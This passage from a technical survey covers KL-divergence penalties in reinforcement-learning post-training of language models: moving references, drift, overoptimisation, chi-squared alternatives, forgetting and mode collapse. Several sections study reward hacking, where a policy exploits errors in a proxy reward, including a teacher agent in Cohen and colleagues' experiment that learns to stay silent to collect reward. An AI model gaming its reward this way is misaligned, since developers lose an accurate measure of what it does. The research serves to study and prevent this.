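Prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL), a 2025 method from Liu and colleagues, keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* explains that ordinary training stalls after a few hundred steps because the accumulated divergence from a fixed reference eventually dominates the objective. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) also resets the reference. Each reset copies a recent version of the policy into the reference and clears the optimiser's running averages, so the penalty starts again from zero. Between resets, the penalty still maintains entropy and discourages overfitting to spurious rewards.

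Each reset weakens the policy's connection to the original model. As with the moving prior in Ψ-learning, training for i stages, each to its optimum, gives the same policy as keeping the original reference and shrinking the coefficient to β/i. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared these two procedures in RLHF. Shrinking β clearly beat a fixed β, and resets did better still. The paper's explanation is that each reset keeps the policy near a region where the reward model had already proved reliable, which a smaller β does not ensure. In practice, stages also stop before their optimum, so the two procedures need not lead to the same policy.

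*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) makes a theoretical case for resets. The policy can improve much only if the penalty towards the base model is weak, but a weak penalty does not stop the policy from losing good answers that the base model could produce. With resets, the policy provably keeps these answers and still converges to the maximum reward, provided that training solves each stage accurately enough.

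The February 2026 proposal from He and colleagues moves the reference continuously, by penalising distance from both the original model and the current policy π_t. Their full method, Dual-regularized Advantage Regression, samples answers from π_t and fine-tunes on them with weights

( p(y|x) / π_t(y|x) )^α · exp( A(x, y)/β )

where A is the answer's advantage. With α = 0.5, an answer that has become four times as probable as it was under the original model gets half the weight that its advantage alone would give it. Unlike resets, this keeps a permanent pull towards the original model whenever α is above zero. He and colleagues tested it on human-preference tasks, so its value for reasoning with checkable rewards is still unknown.

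### What limits drift when β is zero

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that without a penalty, the objective no longer refers to the base model. The policy still starts as the base model, and several features of training slow how quickly it moves away from it.

Clipping limits how much the policy can change in each batch, but not how far it can move over many batches. At the usual limit of about 20% per batch, a token's probability can rise from 0.01 to 0.95 in 25 batches.

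Small learning rates have a similar effect. Shah and colleagues used 10⁻⁶, and *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that DAPO and DeepSeek's training also take small steps.

Training can reinforce only answers sampled from the current policy, because an answer the model never writes earns no reward. In GRPO, the update also vanishes on any prompt where all the answers in a group are correct, so the policy stops learning from a problem once it reliably solves it.

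Training depends more on fresh samples when there is no penalty. Shah and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on a number puzzle with an asynchronous system, in which the policy learns from answers its older versions wrote. Runs without a penalty became unstable, while adding k1 to the reward or k3 to the loss at β = 0.005 kept training stable.

The strength of the effective penalty then depends largely on the length of the run. As in Ψ-learning, t exact updates, each with coefficient τ, are equivalent to a single penalty of β = τ/t. Qu and colleagues show that GRPO, by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, implicitly sets τ to that value, which is 0.5 when half the answers are correct. Five exact updates at τ = 0.5 would match β = 0.1. A real gradient step covers only a fraction of an exact update, so t is not the number of training steps.

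## Whether the penalty prevents reward hacking

Developers use the KL penalty in RLHF mainly to prevent reward hacking. They can optimise only a proxy for what they want, such as a reward model's score, and too much optimisation can make the real results worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as the stage at which raising the proxy reward lowers the true reward. The argument for the penalty goes as follows:

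1. The reward model is accurate, on average, on text that the reference policy writes, because people compared text of that kind.
2. KL divergence measures how far the policy's text has moved from the reference's.
3. A policy with a small KL divergence therefore writes text that the reward model scores accurately.

A reward model that is accurate on average over the reference model's outputs can still be badly wrong about one text in a million. Optimisation raises the probability of texts with inflated scores, so the penalty has to be strong enough to keep them rare.

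### What a KL budget permits

Suppose the reference writes some kind of bad text with probability q, and the policy raises this to α while leaving everything else in proportion. The divergence is

α·log(α/q) + (1 − α)·log[ (1 − α)/(1 − q) ]

and no policy can reach the same frequency with less. When α = 1, this is −log q. Making a one-in-a-million text certain therefore takes 13.8 nats, or 0.014 nats per token over 1,000 tokens.

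| KL budget, nats | Per token, over 1,000 tokens | Highest frequency of a one-in-a-million text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 0.001 | 9.5% |
| 6 | 0.006 | 48% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 76% |
| 13.8 | 0.0138 | 100% |

Ziegler and colleagues used KL targets of 6 and 10 nats in their style tasks. With a fixed coefficient of β = 0.1, the KL penalty for always writing the bad text is 1.38, so a policy that does this beats the reference if the text's reward is more than 1.38 above the reference's average.

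Fine-tuning can change the frequency of any kind of text by at most √(KL/2), so a very small KL divergence guarantees a small change. The maximum is 10 percentage points at 0.02 nats, but from 2 nats upwards the bound no longer limits the change. At the divergences common in RLHF, whether the penalty prevents reward hacking depends on whether the rare, high-scoring texts are good or bad.

### Measuring overoptimisation

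Measuring true reward throughout training would require many human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with the gold model and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

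Gold reward rose at first and then fell. If d is the square root of KL(π||p), the curves that fitted best were

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d·(a − b·log d)

best-of-n sampling: gold reward = d·(a − b·d)

Here a and b are constants fitted separately for each method, and zero is the reference's average gold reward. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1. If the fit still holds beyond the peak, the policy's gold reward falls back to the reference's average at e times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so policies trained against them could move further from the reference before their gold reward fell. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence.

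### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the reference and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. It optimises the reward without training the policy. If no two answers ever tie, its divergence from the reference is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Let F be the share of the reference's answers that score below a given answer. All n − 1 other draws score lower with probability F^(n−1), and any of the n draws could be the winner, so selection multiplies the answer's probability by n·F^(n−1). The logarithm of this factor is log n + (n − 1)·log F, and log F averages −1/n for the winner, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. It grows slowly, from 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 to 10.0 at n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n curve using data up to 1,000 samples and then confirmed its prediction at 60,000.

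When answers can tie or repeat, the formula gives an upper bound on the divergence. Attaching a random number to each answer to break ties makes the formula exact for the answer-number pairs, and dropping the number cannot increase the divergence. In the earlier three-outcome example, the best of four draws has a divergence of 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and also more to overoptimise. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard two methods have optimised. A change in style increases the divergence even if it has no effect on reward, and a small, targeted change can alter behaviour greatly. This counts against the second step of the argument for the penalty.

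### Does the penalty do more than early stopping?

Gao and colleagues also varied the penalty coefficient. At a given divergence, penalised runs had higher proxy reward but no measurable gain in gold reward. The penalty only made the gold reward settle earlier, as stopping the run would have. This is plausible because the tilted distribution maximises the reward in the objective at a given divergence, and that reward includes the proxy's errors. However, Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to their training settings. Even their runs without a penalty used PPO, which limits each update.

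InstructGPT got better human ratings with a small penalty than with none, which is compatible with this finding. A penalty can greatly improve the model at the end of a run even if stopping an unpenalised run at the right time would have worked equally well. A developer without a gold reward knows neither the right time to stop nor the right β.

Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve to results from DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of gold reward. The curve had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d = √KL fit about as well, so the exact shape remains uncertain. Correcting for answer length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

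More accurate rewards help. Gao and colleagues found that training the reward model on more comparisons gave higher gold reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* notes that they found no explicit law for the effect of dataset size. Gao and colleagues also calculated, but did not test, the benefit of retraining the reward model on fresh data during the run. If the constants stay the same and distances add up, splitting a run into k such stages should add b·d·log k to the final gold reward.

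Recent work on moving references suggests that a fixed penalty can also be too strict. In He and colleagues' 2026 test of helpful dialogue, standard PPO beat the original model 81% of the time, and their two variants with a partly moving reference beat it 88% and 90% of the time. Reward also rose, so the extra optimisation had not yet caused harm that the judge, another language model, could detect.

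### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study a proxy reward that equals the true utility V plus an error X. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They find that the effect of optimising the proxy depends on how often the reference policy produces extreme errors.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−ct) with c > 0. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any reward level M and any ε > 0, some policy has an average proxy reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference below ε.

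Such a policy can be built by raising the total probability of scores above some large t to c/t, while keeping relative probabilities the same on each side of t. Scores above t then contribute at least c to the average, because each is at least t. The divergence is at most about (c/t)·log(1/P(score > t)). With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t increases. The table uses c = 10.

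| Chance of a score above t under the reference | t | Chance under the policy | Gain in proxy reward | KL, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t³ (heavy tail) | 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 1/t³ (heavy tail) | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 |
| e^(−t) (light tail) | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 9.9 |
| e^(−t) (light tail) | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 10.0 |

If the true utility is light-tailed, a policy with a tiny divergence can hardly change average utility. Almost all of its gain in proxy reward is then error, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart.

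The theorem proves that such policies exist but not that training finds them. With a fixed penalty coefficient, the normaliser Z is infinite and the objective has no maximum. Kwa and colleagues expect both reward and divergence to grow in that case, which might still improve true utility. They think failure is more likely under a cap on KL, because the policy can then gain most by making its rare exploits more extreme. Limiting rewards to a fixed range prevents the problem, but it could mislead an agent whose real gains and losses are heavy-tailed, such as one that trades stocks.

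Light-tailed errors that are independent of utility are much less harmful. With normally distributed errors, for example, tilting multiplies each outcome's probability by exp(V/β)·exp(X/β), where V is utility and X is the error, so V receives the same tilt as it would under a perfect reward. Average utility rises as β falls, without limit if utility has no upper bound, but some of the KL divergence goes to raising X instead of V. If V and X are both normal with variance 1, a KL divergence of 2 nats raises average V by 1.41, compared with 2 under a perfect reward.

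In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold reward fell at high divergence, which independent, light-tailed errors cannot explain. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depended on utility. For instance, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and a policy may then produce answers so long that they become worse.

An error that averages zero at every level of utility can still cause trouble. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, V is normal with variance 1, and the error has variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. The highest proxy scores then come from mediocre answers with large errors. As one accepts only higher and higher scores, average utility approaches 1, the top of the noisy range, instead of growing without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but within that range higher utility still makes a high score more likely.)

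Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 texts by Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal. On random tokens, the smaller model's scores also looked roughly normal, but Starling's were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling scored unusually highly. Producing the best one 1% of the time would take 13.35 nats of KL divergence and, by the scores they report, raise average reward by only about 0.019. Their search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and they expect that future sources of reward may have heavier tails.

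### When the reference only imitates people

A policy may stay close to its reference and still do things that the people who produced the training data would never do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to the reference imitating those people imperfectly.

Pre-training aims to make KL(people||reference) small, and the penalty keeps KL(policy||reference) small. Neither limits KL(policy||people). Suppose the reference matches people except that it gives a probability of one in a million to an action they never take. KL(people||reference) is then about a millionth of a nat. If the policy is identical to the reference, the penalty is zero but KL(policy||people) is infinite.

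More data might seem to solve this by teaching the reference to rule out such actions. Cohen and colleagues prove that it need not, even for an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable explanation of human behaviour and prefers those with short programs. Their argument has four steps:

1. Take any explanation of how people behave, and some event that has never happened. A second explanation agrees with the first until the event happens, then predicts behaviour that earns nearly the maximum reward.
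2. The second program has to be longer, because it describes the event, the reward and a search for rewarding behaviour. If this takes 20 extra bits, its prior weight is about a millionth of the first program's.
3. Both make the same predictions until the event happens, so no amount of earlier data can change their relative weights.
4. After the event, the imitator still gives the reward-seeking behaviour a probability of about one in a million. A policy can switch to it for about 13.9 nats in total, however long it then continues.

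With more data, the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex, but extremely slowly, so the safe KL budget hardly grows. The theorem matters only if near-maximal reward is dangerous, which Cohen and colleagues argue is likely for a capable agent with an imperfect reward. The ideal imitator cannot be computed, so the theorem does not directly describe a neural network.

They tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model, which played a student and was also the reference model for an agent playing the teacher. A sentiment classifier scored the student's replies, and the agent earned more reward for more positive ones. They could not find a fixed penalty that worked, because small penalties became irrelevant once the agent found a rewarding strategy and large ones prevented learning. They therefore built a hard limit on the KL divergence into the policy,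 set at 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation.

With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then often said nothing either, and an empty reply counts as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, because once the silence had started, continued silence was also likely under the reference. With 10 nats, the teacher stayed silent only part of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the original model's teaching as better than the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and better than the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

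Empty replies were at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same total KL budget, although the average divergence per token was lower. A small per-token KL is therefore no evidence that behaviour has changed little. The experiment shows that a policy can move its reference into a simple pattern with little KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not test the claim that dangerous, highly rewarded strategies are simple.

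One proposal is a more cautious reference policy, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any explanation of the data that is still reasonably plausible. It therefore rules out any action that one of those explanations rules out. With high probability, a policy within a given KL budget of this reference is also within that budget of the people the reference imitates. The reference's probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks a person for help. No one knows how to compute such a reference for a large model, so the proposal is purely theoretical.

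### Chi-squared penalties

Another proposal changes the divergence instead of the reference. The chi-squared divergence is

χ²(π||p) = Σ_y p(y)·( π(y)/p(y) − 1 )² = E_π[ π(y)/p(y) ] − 1

The χ² divergence averages the probability ratio, while KL averages its logarithm, so χ² penalises large increases in the probability of rare texts much more. Raising a text's probability from one in a million to 1% gives a KL of only 0.08 nats but a χ² of about 100. In the first row of the heavy-tail table, the policy with a KL of 0.15 nats has a χ² of about 100,000.

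The chi-squared divergence also bounds the change in the proxy's average error, a guarantee that the argument for the KL penalty lacks. If the error has standard deviation s on samples from the reference p, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from p to π changes the average error by at most s·√χ²(π||p). With s = 0.1 and χ² = 4, the change is at most 0.2. Catastrophic Goodhart shows that no similar bound in terms of s and KL can hold in general.

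Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use this to modify DPO. Their method, χPO, replaces log(π/p) in the loss with

π/p + log(π/p)

and clips very large differences. The first term comes from a chi-squared penalty and the second from the usual KL penalty. For rewards between 0 and R, the optimal policy can raise a text's probability by a factor of at most about 1 + R/β, compared with up to exp(R/β) under KL alone. At R = 1 and β = 0.1, these are 11 and about 22,000. In the three-outcome example at β = 1, the combined penalty raises the probability of C from 5% to 13%, while KL alone raises it to 42%.

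Huang and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons χPO needs to match a given policy depends on that policy's χ²-divergence from the reference policy. For DPO, the number depends on the worst-covered policy the network can represent. DPO may therefore produce a bad policy even when the data are good enough to identify a better one.

The guarantee assumes that the network can represent the optimum, and it includes a factor of exp(2R), which is about 22,000 at R = 5. Huang and colleagues attribute this factor to the Bradley–Terry model of preferences. They do not know how to choose the best β from the data.

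A chi-squared penalty also suppresses rare good answers as strongly as rare bad ones. If the reference model solves a maths problem once in 1,000 attempts, a policy that always solves it has a KL of 6.9 nats and a χ² of 999. The penalty therefore seems better suited to unreliable reward models than to reasoning tasks with a dependable checker. Some developers already omit the KL penalty for such tasks.

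### Comparing the penalties

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define a proxy as a reward whose correlation r with the true reward is positive under the reference. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves true reward below the reference's. Measured in standard deviations under the reference, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r)·[ proxy gain − √( (1 − r²)·χ² ) ]

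The proof splits the proxy into r times the true reward and an uncorrelated remainder. Changing the policy can raise the remainder's average by at most the square root. With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, for example, a proxy gain of 0.8 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.25. The formula can show that a policy has improved, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find such a policy. Using it requires an estimate of r.

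For tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to the states and actions that the policy encounters, rather than to its choice of action in each state. The difference matters in their glucose simulator, where the policy gives insulin to a patient with diabetes. Doses slightly smaller than the reference policy's at every step are still close to its choices, but they can lead to dangerous glucose levels. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two approaches are equivalent.

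The table shows the median true reward over five runs, using each penalty's best coefficient. In the RLHF test, a large reward model provided the true reward and a smaller one provided the proxy.

| Task | Reference | No penalty | KL, actions | χ², actions | KL, states and actions | χ², states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
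| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – |

In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary KL penalty prevented severe reward hacking in every task, including RLHF. They compared trained policies and not the best point of each unpenalised run, so their results do not show that the penalty beats early stopping. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, policies trained with penalties on actions alone barely improved on the reference policy.

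Including states improved the result in all four of the other tasks. Switching from KL to chi-squared made little difference when the penalty covered actions alone, but it improved the result further when the penalty also covered states, most clearly in the gridworld. In RLHF, the difference was 0.13 and the KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27, so this difference is weak evidence for replacing KL in chatbot training. Chi-squared also worked over a wider range of coefficients. That may be more useful in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best coefficients using the true reward, which a developer could not do.

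Penalising states requires training a second network alongside the policy to estimate how much more often the policy reaches each state than the reference does, so the penalty is only as accurate as that estimate. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition of reward hacking, which treats the proxy's correlation with the true reward under the reference as what a designer mainly knows about the proxy.

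## What the penalty preserves: knowledge and diversity

Preserving a model's old abilities and keeping its outputs varied are different things, though developers often credit the KL penalty with both. A model trained on mathematics could forget how to write code and still solve each problem in many ways, or it could remember everything and give one fixed answer to each prompt. Old abilities depend largely on how the model responds to prompts outside the training set, which the penalty does not cover. For a training prompt, the exact optimum shows how much variety the objective allows.

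### Forgetting under reinforcement learning

Networks often get worse at old tasks while learning new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared forgetting under supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, and OpenVLA 7B, a robot-control model, on picking up a can. The supervised models imitated correct answers from other sources, such as DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics. The reinforcement learning runs used a reward of 1 for success and no KL penalty.

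Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between learning a new task and keeping old abilities. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill while scores on unrelated tests stayed almost constant. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the new task, but the models lost old abilities, most sharply after mathematics training. On the chemistry task, supervised fine-tuning showed the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

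"RL's Razor" tests what predicts forgetting on a smaller task, in which a network must label an image of a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity. Many different policies are therefore perfectly accurate. The network had also learned to recognise clothing, and forgetting was measured by its accuracy on clothing after training on the parity task. The predictors were compared across about 500 runs for each training method, counting intermediate checkpoints. A quadratic in the forward KL, KL(p||π), explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, where p is the original model and the inputs come from the new task. The reverse KL explained 93%, and measures of weight change explained 34% to 58%. In the language model experiments, the forward KL explained 71%.

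The small advantage of the forward KL does not make it a better penalty. If the original model is wrong half the time, a policy with 99% accuracy has a forward KL of at least 1.6 nats, and this minimum grows without limit as accuracy approaches 100%. The reverse KL can be as low as log 2, or 0.69 nats, even at perfect accuracy. A forward KL penalty would therefore partly penalise the model for eliminating errors, which is the purpose of training.

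### Why on-policy training may stay close

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning trains on the model's own samples and lowers the probability of wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these two differences separately on the chemistry questions. A version of REINFORCE that learned only from the model's correct answers retained old abilities about as well as GRPO, while an offline method that also learned from wrong answers forgot roughly as much as supervised fine-tuning. These results suggest that reinforcement learning forgets less mainly because it trains on the model's own samples.

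With a yes-or-no reward, the original model conditioned on success has the smallest reverse KL of any policy that is always correct. Conditioning removes wrong answers and keeps the relative probabilities of the correct ones. Suppose a model gives two acceptable labels probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 and a wrong one 0.1. Conditioning on success changes the acceptable labels' probabilities to 2/3 and 1/3, at a divergence of 0.11 nats. A model fitted to a supervised dataset that always uses the second label is equally accurate, but its divergence is 1.20 nats. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained a digit model on labels chosen to minimise the divergence, it forgot even less than the models trained by reinforcement learning.

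They also prove that policy gradients converge to the closest successful policy the model can represent. The proof assumes a kind of policy family that neural networks do not generally form. It also assumes that each update almost completely fits the current policy conditioned on success, which a small gradient step does not do. The theorem therefore explains a tendency but does not guarantee the result.

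Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same advantage for reinforcement learning in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic, then measured how much its performance fell on the other two tasks and on mathematics and safety. Runs with the penalty (β = 0.05) and without it (β = 0) had similar trade-offs between learning and forgetting, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. The penalty was therefore not the main reason the models retained their abilities.

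One result complicates the explanation based on divergence. Supervised training on the initial model's own correct answers caused substantially more forgetting than reinforcement learning for a similar performance gain, even though those answers in principle come from the successful policy closest to the initial model. This is probably because repeated training on a limited set of texts makes the model overfit to them instead of learning the distribution they came from. Generating new answers at the start of each epoch greatly reduced forgetting, which supports this explanation, and it takes less compute than sampling at every step.

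Chen and colleagues also simulated the two KL directions with normal distributions, one representing old knowledge and one the new task. When the policy had a single peak, minimising the forward KL caused slightly less forgetting. When it had a separate peak for each task, minimising the reverse KL caused less, because the new peak could move while the old one stayed in place. However, *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) points out in a review of related work that such comparisons also depend on the target distributions. If one objective fits only new data and the other fits a mixture that includes old behaviour, the objectives differ in more than KL direction.

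### When reinforcement learning still forgets

Later findings differ on how general this retention is. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found little forgetting when robot models learned a series of tasks by reinforcement learning, but severe forgetting when they learned by supervised fine-tuning. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found catastrophic forgetting under both methods when models that process images and text learned five tasks in turn: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts.

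The choice of tasks may explain the difference. Luo and colleagues chose datasets released between May and October 2025, on which the base model initially did poorly. Some earlier studies used datasets two to seven years older than the model, so its pre-training data may have included similar material, making the skills easier to retain.

In experiments by Luo and colleagues, the usual GRPO penalty did not reduce forgetting and made new tasks harder to learn. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that the penalty had only a modest effect. Luo and colleagues argue that it uses the wrong prompts, because it measures divergence on the current task, while forgetting is a change in behaviour on earlier tasks. A small divergence limits the loss of average reward on an old task only if it is measured on that task's prompts or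 similar ones.

Old prompts may be private or expensive to store, so Luo and colleagues propose a substitute. After each task, their method identifies the weights that changed most and penalises further changes to them. It consistently reduced forgetting in models of three sizes. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that weight changes predicted forgetting poorly, but changes to a few weights could matter a great deal even if the total change does not predict forgetting.

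Other evidence also suggests that no single measure of drift explains forgetting. In a small experiment, *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) compared a supervised model with one that learned from a teacher's feedback on its own outputs. The two models' outputs had drifted almost equally far, yet the supervised model retained 83% of its earlier performance while the other model retained 95%. The experiment measured drift by maximum mean discrepancy, a different distance between distributions, so it does not directly test KL. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that reinforcement learning preserved more of a Qwen model's internal circuits than supervised fine-tuning, but learned the new task more slowly.

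### Diversity at the optimum

Suppose a checker accepts two answers, and the reference produces the first nine times as often as the second. Both earn a reward of 1, so the optimum keeps the odds between them at 9 to 1 for every β. A weaker penalty makes wrong answers less likely but doesn't change these odds. If a reward model instead scores one answer 0.1 higher than the other, β = 0.01 multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-scoring answer by e^10, about 22,000. The optimum then almost never produces the lower-scoring answer unless it was far more likely under the reference.

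GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue from such cases that the objective itself often calls for a loss of diversity. Two answers with reference probabilities p₁ and p₂ are equally likely at the optimum only if

r₂ − r₁ = β·log( p₁/p₂ )

Suppose the pre-trained model favours one answer over another by 9 to 1, and β = 0.01. The rarer answer needs a reward advantage of 0.022 to become equally likely. With no advantage, the original odds remain, and with an advantage of 0.1, it becomes about 2,400 times as likely as the other answer. Few reward models are precise enough to justify choosing between answers based on such small differences.

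*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same optimum, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. Its proof shows that every answer with a nonzero reference probability keeps a nonzero probability. GX-Chen and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires all high-reward answers to have high probability, so both results are correct under their own definitions. The stricter definition matters in practice because an answer with a probability of one in a trillion will almost never appear in ten samples. But when rewards are equal, the phrase "designed to mode collapse" is too strong, because the objective preserves an imbalance already present in the reference.

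### Does the direction of KL matter?

A flexible enough model can match a whole target distribution by minimising either reverse or forward KL. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the common rule of thumb, that reverse KL concentrates on one peak while forward KL covers them all, holds when the model is too simple to represent the target, such as a single normal distribution fitted to two peaks. In KL-regularised reinforcement learning, changing the direction of the penalty also changes the target. Both penalties can favour one answer or several, depending on β, the rewards and the reference, and both preserve the reference's odds between equally rewarded answers.

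The direction of the penalty still makes a large difference to lower-scoring answers. Take two answers with equal reference probabilities and a reward difference of 0.1. At β = 0.01, the reverse penalty favours the higher-reward answer by odds of 22,000 to 1, but the forward penalty favours it by only 20 to 1. The original claim that coverage depends mainly on other factors is therefore too broad. The later conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* more carefully lists the type of regulariser among the factors that determine the target.

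### Making good answers equally likely

GX-Chen and colleagues propose Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which changes the rewards so that all good answers become equally likely at the optimum. In each batch, the program finds the answers above a reward threshold and picks the one the reference considers most probable, z, as an anchor. It then replaces the reward of every good answer y with

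r(z) + β·log[ p(z) / p(y) ]

Tilting the reference by this reward cancels p(y), so every good answer gets the same weight. In the 9-to-1 example at β = 0.01, the rarer answer gets a bonus of 0.022.

In the simplest test, Qwen2.5-3B had to output either 1 or 2 and earned the same reward for both. In almost all ordinary training runs, the model ended up giving only one number, while many MARA runs kept a near-even mix. Qwen3-1.7B was then trained for creative conversation and scored with a second reward model not used in training.

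| Method | Training reward | Second reward model | Distinct kinds of answer | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| REINFORCE leave-one-out | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The gains in diversity are modest, since the counts of distinct answers have standard errors of about 0.25 and semantic diversity did not recover. In drug design, MARA found more high-scoring molecules on average than an established method, but broader measures of chemical variety stayed about the same.

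MARA also removes some of the protection the reference provides. Above the threshold, a less natural text gets a larger bonus, so nonsense that a faulty reward model rates highly becomes as likely at the optimum as a sensible answer. Giving every correct text equal probability may also be undesirable, because one solution can have many clumsy rewordings. MARA best suits tasks with reliable rewards and answers that differ in substance.

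### Choosing the distribution first

MARA is an example of distribution matching, which chooses the distribution the finished model should have and then fits the model to it. Korbak and colleagues contrast this with reward maximisation, which scores individual texts and trains a policy to achieve a high average score. In their example, a model's texts should mention women half the time. A score for a single text cannot express this goal by itself, because maximising a reward for mentioning women would make every text mention them.

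Suppose the reference mentions women in 20% of its texts. The distribution closest to it in reverse KL that raises this rate to 50% multiplies the probability of those texts by 2.5 and that of all others by 0.625. Maximising reward with a KL penalty gives the same distribution if texts that mention women earn a reward of 1, all others earn 0, and β = 1/log 4, or about 0.72. The two approaches can therefore lead to the same policy, but distribution matching specifies the 50% directly, while reward maximisation requires finding the β that produces it.

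Distributional policy gradients, one method for fitting the target, define it through unnormalised weights P(y) that sum to Z. The method minimises the forward KL from the target to the policy, with gradient

−(1/Z)·E_π[ ( P(y)/π(y) )·∇log π(y) ]

This resembles a policy gradient with a reward of P(y)/π(y), except that there is no average reward to maximise, because the average of that ratio is always Z if the policy gives every text some probability. A ratio above Z means that a text is still too rare compared with the target. Korbak and colleagues used the resemblance to adopt the baseline from reinforcement learning, subtracting Z from the ratio to reduce noise.

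With a KL penalty, reward maximisation is also distribution matching, with the tilted distribution as its target. Plain reward maximisation has no such target.

### Sharpening during training

Reinforcement learning often improves a model's first attempts by concentrating probability on answers it already favoured, which researchers call sharpening. In GX-Chen and colleagues' ordinary runs, when the model stopped producing one of two equally good numbers, it usually kept producing the one the base model preferred. The objective's exact optimum would have preserved the base model's odds between the two numbers, so the objective alone cannot explain a complete collapse unless those odds were already extreme.

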